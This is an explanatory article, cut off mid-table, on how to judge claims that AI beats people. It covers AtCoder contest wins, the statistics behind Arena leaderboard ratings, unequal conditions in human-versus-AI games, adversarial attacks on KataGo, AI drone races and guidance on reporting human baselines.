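AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, holds the AtCoder Heuristic Contest series. Entrants write programs for problems with no known best solution, such as routing and scheduling. The programs are ranked by score, according to *ALE-Bench* (2025), an AI benchmark built from past contests. Each contest lasts from four hours to two weeks. AtCoder also holds annual world finals, with one division for heuristic problems and another for algorithm problems that have exact answers.

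| Contest | Human opponents | AI system | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic Contest 047, May 2025 | about 1,000 | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | 21st |
| World final, heuristic, 2025 | 12 finalists | OpenAI | 2nd |
| Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | 1st |
| World final, heuristic, July 2026 | finalists | OpenAI | 1st |
| World final, algorithm, July 2026 | 12 finalists | OpenAI | 1st |

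In *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI described its agent's 21st place as a turning point. The agent kept entering and won for the first time in December, using about $1,300 of computing. In January, Aliyeva (2026) reported the victory for the Azerbaijani news site Azernews in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*.

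That headline is true, but it describes one four-hour contest with one problem. An agent with a 10% chance of winning each contest would have about a 65% chance of winning at least one of ten. Sakana AI published the agent's earlier results alongside the win and calculated that the agent's overall rating would put it 66th among active contestants. The rating is a better guide than the win to the agent's skill up to that point, although it may lag if the agent is improving quickly.

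The world finals are less open to this kind of selection because the organisers announced the matches between people and AI in advance. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat OpenAI's system after ten hours, and heise online reported the AI's defeat in *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). OpenAI, which sponsored the event, still publicised the result. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the company called it the first time an AI had finished in the top three of a major programming and math competition.

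One narrow loss did not show whether the system was better or worse than Dębiak. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) again lists a single problem for the 2026 final and offers an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beats the AI and finishes first. Nobody did both. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to help humans. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score.

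The next day OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division. It solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

If the AI and the 12 human finalists in the algorithm division had been equally good, the AI would have had a 1 in 13 chance of coming first. Its first place is therefore at most 13 times as likely if it was better than the finalists as it is if they were equally good. The margin of the win is much stronger evidence, and so is the decisive win in the other division. Together they make it very unlikely that the AI was only as good as the finalists.

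Later contests may make such comparisons harder. Until August 2026, people in the heuristic contests could use generative AI for ideas and code, but could not have it repeatedly improve a solution automatically. Some of the human scores may therefore have included help from AI. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans most uses in short contests from 29 August, because AI had become so capable that contestants' own reasoning mattered less. For long contests, AtCoder plans separate divisions for people without generative AI and entrants who use it. If both divisions get the same problems, observers can still compare the scores.

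## What a narrow lead on an arena leaderboard means

An arena ranks AI models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, runs the best-known one, Text Arena. It grew out of a research project called Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, the project's paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

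A true lead of 7 points would mean Carbon wins about 51% of its comparisons with Argon. The measured lead is also small enough to be luck.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, two models answer it without showing their names, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Each AI model i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

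P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Votes from a model's matchups with any opponent help estimate its strength, so Arena can compare Carbon with Argon even if few visitors have seen them side by side. The 51% is therefore mostly a prediction based on how both did against other models.

Only differences between strengths matter, so the operator has to fix one model's rating as a reference point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena set an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. The arena counted a tie as half a win for each side. As in chess, a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, but a model's rating of 1,527 can't be compared with a chess player's rating of 1527.

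Chatbot Arena once used the Elo system, which adjusts the ratings after each result. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) notes that an Elo ranking depends on a setting for how far one result moves a rating. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together and doesn't need that setting.

### What a few points are worth

The table converts each lead into a win probability, as with chess ratings, and then applies the same power formula as for matches to calculate how many votes are needed to detect that lead. The calculation assumes that visitors compare the two models directly and never call a tie.

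| Lead in points | Leader's win probability | Votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 950,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 25 | 53.6% | about 1,500 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |

Ties slightly reduce the number of votes needed because they lower the variance, as draws do in chess. In mid-November, Arena's list without ties contained about three-quarters as many votes for the leading models as its main list, so a 10-point lead on the main list would take about 7,100 votes in total.

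Arena showed Carbon leading the category for software and IT prompts by a single point. Confirming that lead would take nearly a million votes comparing it directly with the runner-up. Carbon had only 4,262 votes against all its opponents, and the whole category had 3.1 million for all 427 models.

A lead can also be real but make little difference to users. Carbon was 24 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that joined the list in February. That is far more than luck would explain, but voters would still prefer the older model's answer in about 47 of 100 comparisons.

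### The interval around a rating

Arena used to calculate its confidence intervals by resampling. It drew votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, until it had a new set of the same size, and then fitted the ratings to that set. It repeated this many times, and the middle 95% of a model's ratings formed its interval. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena replaced this method in July 2025 with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

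For a model that wins about half its comparisons, the interval extends roughly 680/√n points either side of the rating, where n is the number of votes. That gives 10 points for Carbon, which matches the figure in *AI大模型周榜*, a weekly rankings report from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). By this formula, an interval of 1 point either side would take about 460,000 votes. In practice it would take more, because Arena gives extra weight to less common pairings, which widens the intervals. One older Anthropic model has 194,909 votes and an interval of 3 points either side, about twice what the formula gives.

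Argon's interval is 5 points either side of its rating. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin for the difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. The 95% interval for Carbon's lead therefore runs from −4 to 18. The result favours "Carbon is better" over "the two are equal" by at most about 2 to 1, even before allowing for the luck that a first-place model tends to have had.

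The lead also grew while Carbon's vote count barely changed. In Arena's mid-November list, Carbon was 4 points ahead with 4,273 votes. By 22 November it was 7 points ahead. Carbon had 11 fewer votes, presumably because Arena had filtered some out, while Argon had gained more than 6,000 votes and dropped 2 points.

*Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September with 1,509 points and that Argon overtook it four days later with 1,525. By 22 November, their scores had fallen to 1,507 and 1,520. Regression to the mean would produce small declines like these, but ratings also shift when new models join and when Arena changes its filters.

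### Why a rank needs its own interval

How many places a model could move depends on how close its neighbours' ratings are, as well as on the interval around its own rating. In the mid-November list, the models Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro both had intervals of 10 points either side. Carbon could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 3rd, while Kimi, listed 24th, could have ranked anywhere from 9th to 50th.

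Arena calls the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst the rank spread. Arena's *Ranking Method* defines the best possible rank as one more than the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap.

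This rule misses some real differences. Argon had 1,522 points, plus or minus 5, and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,511, plus or minus 6. The intervals just touched, and the rank spreads of 1–3 and 1–8 overlapped, so Arena counted the models as tied. But the gap was 11 points, and its margin of error was √(5² + 6²), or about 8. Two equal models would be that far apart less than 1% of the time.

Requiring that two ratings' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether the ratings differ, because it allows for one rating being far too high while the other is far too low, which is unlikely. A proper test uses the standard error of the difference, ideally including the covariance between the two ratings, since they come from the same fit.

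*SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, has a similar example. Claude Opus 4.8 entered with two different sets of software tools. Its rating intervals overlapped, at 1.10 to 8.95 with one set and −6.91 to 1.33 with the other on the paper's own scale. But its rank intervals, 1–6 and 7–9, did not overlap, so the first version ranked higher in at least 95% of the resampled tournaments. No two neighbours in the ranking of 11 entrants could be told apart at the 95% level.

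Although Arena's rule overstates the uncertainty in comparing two models chosen in advance, its rank spreads can be too narrow for the ranking as a whole. With 427 intervals, about 21 should miss the true rating even if the method works perfectly, and one miss can change several models' spreads. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) limits the chance of even one such error across the whole list. On a public set of about 140,000 arena votes, its intervals matched Arena's for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

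All these intervals measure luck in the votes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which ranks models in its own arenas, warns that resampling the same comparisons doesn't show how the results would change with new answers or different judges. The resampling also treats the comparisons as independent, which may be wrong when several share a prompt. Other errors stay the same size however many people vote.

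### Two votes that changed first place

Huang and colleagues tested how few votes they would have to remove to change a ranking. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check that the order had changed.

In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to swap first and second place, both held by versions of GPT-4. The second-place version had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

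| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena result mostly shows that the top two models were almost level, which a good confidence interval would already have shown. Even a statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes. If two models meet 10,000 times, the winner needs about 5,098 votes for significance, and removing 197 of the winner's votes, or 2% of the total, would reverse the result. With a million votes, removing about 0.2% would reverse a lead that was just significant. The fraction of votes that can flip a ranking is therefore a poor measure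 of how much evidence supports it.

The study's findings on the quality of the votes are more worrying. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated both decisive votes as atypical of what users would prefer. Rankings on MT-bench were much more robust, perhaps because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena asked for poems or film recommendations, and such requests may have no clearly better answer.

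Careless votes pull every win probability toward 50%. If 10% of votes were random, a 10-point lead would shrink to about 9 points, but the same model would normally stay ahead. Biased votes are much more harmful. If 3% of voters recognised one model and always chose it, that model would gain about 10 points over an equal rival, and collecting more votes with the same bias would not correct the error. Huang and colleagues cite research in which attackers could accurately identify the model behind an answer. They also cite other work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

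Arena has added several defences. Since September 2025 it has removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It discards conversations where the user tries to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also limits how often the same prompt can count.

### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4.

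Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has an interval of 10 points either side. On average, the highest-rated one will score about 10 points too high, which is more than Carbon's lead over Argon. If more votes narrowed the intervals to 3 points either side, luck would add only about 3 points, so more votes help with this part of the problem.

New votes do not help if the versions differ in ways that voters notice, because the company can release the one with the most appealing tone. Its rating would stay high, but it would partly measure how well the company had fitted the model to the arena.

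Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more of the arena's data than others, with an estimated 19.2% going to Google and 20.4% to OpenAI. In their experiments, even a limited amount of extra arena data improved results by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. Such gains may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

The arena's operator disputed the study, arguing that a company does not make the testing unfair to its rivals by submitting more models than they do. But even if every company is free to do the same, the published ratings favour those that test the most versions. This makes it harder for readers to tell which model is best, whether or not the rules are fair to the companies.

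Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, until the model has enough new votes. Under rules updated in April 2026, a company that wants an early score must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score's publication. It must also give Arena access for at least 30 days. Neither change prevents a company from choosing among many versions first. Arena could remove the lucky part of the winner's score by counting only new votes.

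### Length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, even if its content is no better. Arena's main list tries to correct for this with what it calls style control. Arena explains that it adds further features to the Bradley–Terry model. In a simple version with one feature, the chance that i beats j becomes

1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + βx)))

where x is the difference in length between the two answers and β measures how much voters favour length. Suppose voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Without the extra term, a wordy model would have an undeserved lead of about 35 points over an equal model that always wrote less. With it, β absorbs the preference.

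Correcting for style can change ranks a lot. In late October, a Xiaomi model ranked 11th on Arena's list without style control. Three weeks later, what appears to be the same model, judging by its price and number of votes, ranked 31st on the style-controlled list. An OpenAI model rose from 43rd to 23rd. New entrants and votes may explain a few places of each change, but probably not most of it.

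Neither list is simply the right one. Style control can remove part of the quality it is meant to isolate, since a longer answer may be better for covering more, and people may find headings useful. The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that the effect was different for search answers and returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for the search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

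A new source of votes can bring new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The first bias cancels out if each model appears equally often on both sides, but the second gives an advantage to companies whose models people already use. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating model.

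### When voters disagree

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single rating and predicts the result of every pairing from those ratings. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply and A should beat C about 69% of the time. But preferences can be circular, as Gilbert and Wells noted of some games. If C beats A 60% of the time instead, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair. More votes would reduce the statistical uncertainty in that prediction but would not correct it.

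Voters can also want different things. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f, and two groups of voters who would produce the same leaderboard. In the first group, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, the rankings are more mixed, but every comparison between two models still splits 60 to 40 in the same direction.

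Both groups rank a first and f last overall. But 40% of voters in the first group like f most and a least, while f is nobody's favourite in the second. Someone who tried only the top three models would always find their favourite in the second group, but would have a 40% chance of missing it in the first.

Even one person may want different models for different jobs. On 22 November, Carbon was 24 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the text list, according to IT之家. On the list for building web pages, Fable 5.2 was 55 points ahead of Carbon, which gives it about a 58% chance of winning a matchup between the two. IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 with different reasoning settings on the two lists, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

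### What an arena rank says about people

People vote in Text Arena, but all 427 entrants are AI models. Carbon's lead is therefore evidence about which models people prefer, not about whether it writes better answers than a human expert. The ratings could be exactly the same whether every model was worse than an expert or every model was better.

Voters are not necessarily experts. Arena classifies only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, and a visitor who asks a hard question may not be able to tell which answer is correct. Chiang and colleagues described the platform's ultimate measure as "human satisfaction". That is sensible to measure for a chatbot, but a satisfied user may still have received a wrong answer.

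An arena could rate people on the same scale as models by entering their answers anonymously alongside the models' answers. This would be slow, because visitors write their own prompts, so a person would have to write a new answer for each comparison. Detecting a 50-point gap between a model and a group of experts would take about 380 votes without ties. If an expert needed 20 minutes for each answer, the writing would take nearly 130 hours. Detecting a 10-point gap would take more than 3,000 hours. The arena would also have to delay the model's answers, or visitors would know which answer came from a person.

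## Which people were beaten, and under what conditions

Playing more games reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the contest tests something other than the claim. Suppose a program and a champion would be evenly matched if both used a screen and mouse, but the program reads the game's data directly and wins 60% of their games. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate extends about 10 points either side of 60% after 100 games, and less than 1 point after 20,000. The longer match measures the program's skill under those conditions very precisely, but it still doesn't show that its strategy is better.

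### Rules and interfaces

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a game between a person and a machine can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they perceive, how they can act, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have compiled for them and how much computing power they have. Only the person gets tired or nervous. The person usually has the advantage in general knowledge, and can guess in an unfamiliar video game that they should collect coins and avoid fire.

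OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, could read the health and attack strength of every visible unit at once, while a person had to click on each one. It also selected abilities and targets directly, without a keyboard or mouse. Its reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but the AI researcher Mike Cook noted that it interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. Its wins therefore reflect both its strategy and its interface. Developers can estimate how much the interface contributed by changing only the interface, as DeepMind did when it tested AlphaStar with and without the camera interface.

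Preparation can also be unequal. IBM's team prepared Deep Blue most thoroughly for the openings it expected from Kasparov, who complained that he had not seen the machine's earlier games. But none of the preparation aimed at him came up in the 1997 match, so this advantage probably made little difference.

It is not obvious which differences a fair contest should remove. Contests between people often have rules about bodies and equipment but treat knowledge and steady nerves as part of skill. Canaan and colleagues point out that calculating further ahead earns a person praise but may seem unfair in a machine. A program's direct access to the game's data seriously weakens the claim that it plans better than a professional Dota 2 team, but not the claim that it can win the game.

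### Choosing the human opponents

The same AI can be reported as better than people, about as good or worse, depending on which people it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of forecasting studies, concluded that bots were better than the public, competitive with active forecasters and worse than the best forecasters. The last comparison is out of date because it used professional results from before the 2026 rounds.

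Effort matters as well as ability. Suppose unpaid volunteers would get 80% of true/false questions right if they tried, but they guess on a fifth of the questions to finish sooner. They will score 74%, and an AI that scores 77% will appear more capable than them. Recruiting more volunteers would only make that misleading result more precise. Metaculus pays its professional forecasters, and its published results for spring 2026 show that each of them answered at least 96 of the 99 shared questions.

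### One person against many runs

A single entrant may work like a group. GreeneiBot2, the top bot in that round, runs several research processes in parallel and combines forecasts from multiple runs. Comparing it with one professional is a little like comparing a group's combined forecast with one member's.

Comparing one model with the average of a group can also favour the people. Suppose a model and ten people are equally skilled, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points on 50–50 questions. If their errors are independent, the average of the ten people's forecasts is wrong by about 3 percentage points. The model would then trail the group by about 1.8 points a question on Metaculus's scale. Shared errors would make this gap smaller.

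Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots too. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots trailed the professionals by around 2 points, less than half the best single bot's deficit. Metaculus warns, however, that luck makes it hard to compare team sizes.

Someone choosing between a forecaster and a bot subscription can reasonably count all the bot's runs as one entrant, but then the price matters. Canaan and colleagues note that replacing a person with a machine is impractical if the machine costs several times as much.

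### Unequal time

In the early FutureEval rounds, people typically had one to three days to forecast, according to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*. If professionals get three days for a question and bots answer in the last 90 minutes, the professionals have more time for research and discussion, but a bot may see news that came out after a professional's last update. That late news might matter more than the extra research for a question about a ceasefire, and less for one about Tesla's quarterly deliveries.

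The average score combines these two effects, and adding questions will not separate them. Metaculus counted only the forecasts that stood at a common cut-off time, which stops either side from using later news but does not give them equal time to work.

### How weak players beat KataGo

Opponents can also learn to beat a particular AI. The Go program KataGo easily beats the best human players in normal games, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a program trained specifically to beat it won 973 of 1,000 games. KataGo was using 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it searches before it plays. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits.

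Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reports that the attacker was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, which worked because KataGo failed to detect the danger. People can learn to use this trick against KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions like these. The original attacker then lost all 400 games against an updated version using 600 visits. The Wilson interval for the attacker's win rate lies below 1%, so luck doesn't explain the result. But the test covered only the old attack, and researchers soon found new ones.

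| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | Original | 97% |
| May 2023, after training on the attack | 600 | Original | 0% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained again | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | New "gift" attack | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | New version of the ring attack | 56% |
| Researchers' version after nine rounds of defence | 512 | New version of the ring attack | 81% |

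In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

For the version in the last row, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but not a new one. They also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and an attacker beat the program 78% of the time. More search and training on known attacks both made KataGo harder to beat, but none of the defences stopped new attacks.

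These results cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, so they don't show whether the version that played Shin Jin-seo in July 2026 had the same weakness.

### Why short matches miss such weaknesses

A champion who meets a program for the first time has little chance of finding a trap like this. If it comes up by accident in one game in 1,000, a five-game match has a 0.5% chance of revealing it, and a run of 60 games has about a 6% chance. An opponent who knows the trap can aim for it in every game. A long winning record against people who don't know the trap is therefore weak evidence of how the program would do against people who do.

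An AI can have a high overall win rate despite a weakness like this. OpenAI Five lost only 0.6% of its public games in April 2019, but Canaan and colleagues report that one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, the chance of such a streak anywhere in those games would be less than one in a billion billion. Either that team was far better than the others, or it had found a weakness it could use repeatedly.

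A commenter in the forum discussion *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* compares an AI that wins 95% of its games with a top human who wins 90% against the same opponents. The AI looks better, but it matters a lot which positions it loses in. If opponents can steer the game into those positions, its win rate may collapse once they learn how.

### Results that do not fit one scale

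Based on its 97% win rate, the original attacker should have been about 620 Elo points stronger than KataGo, which was itself stronger than the best people. Yet amateurs could beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe circular results like these, just as an arena's ratings cannot describe circular preferences among voters.

Ratings are still useful for predicting results against opponents who play in similar ways, but they become unreliable when an opponent has trained to exploit one particular player.

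Another commenter in the same discussion suggests reporting both the rank of the best person an AI beats more than 40% of the time and the rank of the weakest person who beats it more than 60% of the time. For an ordinary player, these ranks would probably be close together. For the vulnerable versions of KataGo, the first would be the rank of the world's top player, and the second could be the rank of an amateur who had learned the trick.

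### Drone races in 2025 and 2026

Conditions also matter in drone racing, where human pilots steer using video from a camera on the drone. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) reports that autonomous drones flew much faster laps than expert pilots at a 2022 event in Zurich when the drones relied on motion capture, which uses equipment around the track to measure a drone's position. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that beat professionals in an arena with measuring equipment but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

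Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The race banned outside positioning aids. The drone raced each champion only once, so its 3–0 record is at most eight times as probable if it was better than the champions as if it was their equal. None of the champions recorded a finishing time against the drone, and the drone did not record one in the final either.

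The times from the other heats are better evidence of speed. The Delft drone's best official time for the two-lap course was about 16.6 seconds, while no person in the knockout finished in under 19 seconds. But its controllers were less reliable at high speed. The one that won the time trial for AI teams crashed on two of its seven flights because of a sensor problem, which the Delft team later corrected. Two other AI teams lost their quarter-finals to people.

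In January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat a different AI drone, from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing, 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone hit a gate and could not recover. A TII researcher said that Kim could recover from a fall but her team's drone could not.

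Kim had nine heats in which to use this strategy, which would have been riskier in a single heat. Suppose a drone wins every heat it finishes but crashes in half of them. A much slower pilot who always finishes will win the other half, so a drone can be faster than the best people without being better at racing them.

The two events do not show that people regained the lead. The pilots, AI systems and formats were all different, and a 5–4 score is almost equally likely whether Kim was slightly better than the AI or equal to it. The score is also consistent with the AI being better.

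The organisers' statement, Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*, called the January race a "like-for-like comparison" because the AI drones had only one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. That gives the two sides a similar view of the track, but they still control their drones differently. In the 2025 Delft system, for example, a neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, while human pilots set only the total thrust and the rates of rotation. Kim had another disadvantage when the AI drone was in front of him. He said that seeing it made him nervous and that it disturbed the air around his own drone.

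News outlets can also keep reporting an old result after a newer one. In October 2026, nine months after Kim's win, Popular Science published *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026). Its summary describes a win over three former world champions, which matches the 2025 race. A championship planned for November 2026 in Ohio could not provide a newer comparison between AI and human pilots, because its rules barred humans from flying, according to DroneLife (2026).

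### Claims that stay within their conditions

The Delft drone won a knockout on that track in April 2025, and neither the unequal conditions nor Kim's later win changes that. The claim that AI drones are better racers than people is much broader. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on rectangular gates and cannot avoid other drones, while people adapt easily to gates of a different shape.

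KataGo's losses are consistent with the claim that it is better than top professionals in normal play. Its creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". The attacks do show that a person could beat the versions that Tseng and colleagues tested.

The attacks were arguably unfair to KataGo. The attackers practised against a frozen copy that could not adapt, and they could check its response in any position. Nobody can test a human champion this way, so people may have undiscovered blind spots too. But novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on many examples of it.

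Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a human. They still see value in unequal contests, partly because researchers often later remove the machine's advantages. Some of those advantages are also useful outside games. A system that can track thousands of objects at once has an unfair advantage in StarCraft, but an air traffic controller could need that same ability.

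## What a claim of outperforming people should report

Readers can account for the people an AI faced, the conditions each side competed under and the number of systems its developer tried only if someone reports them. Since 2024, researchers and public bodies have published guidance on what to report.

### Published guidance

Miller's 2024 article on error bars was an early step. It recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error beside every score and, if two models answer the same questions, reporting the difference between their scores with its own confidence interval. For tests that ask several questions about one passage, it also recommends reporting the number of passages. On one reading test, allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. Miller also estimates that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions, roughly the number needed to detect a 3-point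 difference between two models.

Comparing a model with people requires more information. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines, which are the scores that people get on a test given to AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different questions, and no measure of uncertainty. The newer paper, which Wei co-wrote, proposes replacing "human level" with a scale based on the share of the world's population that could do a task. Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took existing tests, and the scale's accuracy depends on those extrapolations.

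*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed checklist for human baselines. They wrote it for AI companies' reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of it would suit any contest. A company should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited and motivated them, the time and resources they had, their scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the AI's.

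*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also notes that many definitions of dangerous or expert-level AI do not specify whether the people in the comparison may use AI themselves. A model that beats unaided accountants may be no better than accountants who use a similar model.

Public bodies have begun to publish standards too. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for automated tests of language models. The news site Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims limited to what a test covers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union,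 published *Best Practice*. It advises evaluators to check statistical power and says that human baselines "should themselves be statistically robust". But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no rule for when a lead justifies the word "outperforms".

### How often papers meet these standards

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced tests for language models. Only 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the two practices were unrelated, about 5% of the papers would have done both. The review did not assess the quality of the human baselines, and practice may have improved since.

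AI companies' own reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three reports published in spring 2025, before the STREAM checklist existed. All three used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its model but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. So none of the reports had everything a reader would need to compare the model with people on that test.

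When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so even this comparison is partly unfair.

Many papers also make claims that go far beyond what they tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that evaluate AI in fields such as medicine and law. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. An earlier audit of medical papers in top journals found a date in 50.9%, so this omission may be less common in such journals.

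"State of the art" is a similar claim, but it compares a model with other models. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. It checked whether the model with the higher average won on more than 60% of the tasks, led by more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, and would still lead without a fifth of the tasks. In more than half of the pairs, that model failed at least one check. The failure rate was lower, at 39% and 44%, on the two leaderboards for general language models.

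### Five claims and the evidence for each

The table extends the earlier distinction between winning an event, being as good as the opponents and being better than the best people. It covers games without draws. For a test with questions, the same rules apply to the difference between the two sides' scores, with zero in place of 50%.

| Claim | Interval for the AI's win probability | Sample | Opponents | Replication |
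|---|---|---|---|---|
| It won this event | None | The event itself | Whoever entered | None |
| It is not grossly worse than its opponents | Low end above 20% | Two straight wins can be enough | Named people who are trying to win | None, if the organisers announced the match beforehand |
| It is equal to them within 5 points | Whole 90% interval between 45% and 55% | About 856 games if the sides are exactly equal | The same named people throughout | None, if the organisers fixed the margin beforehand |
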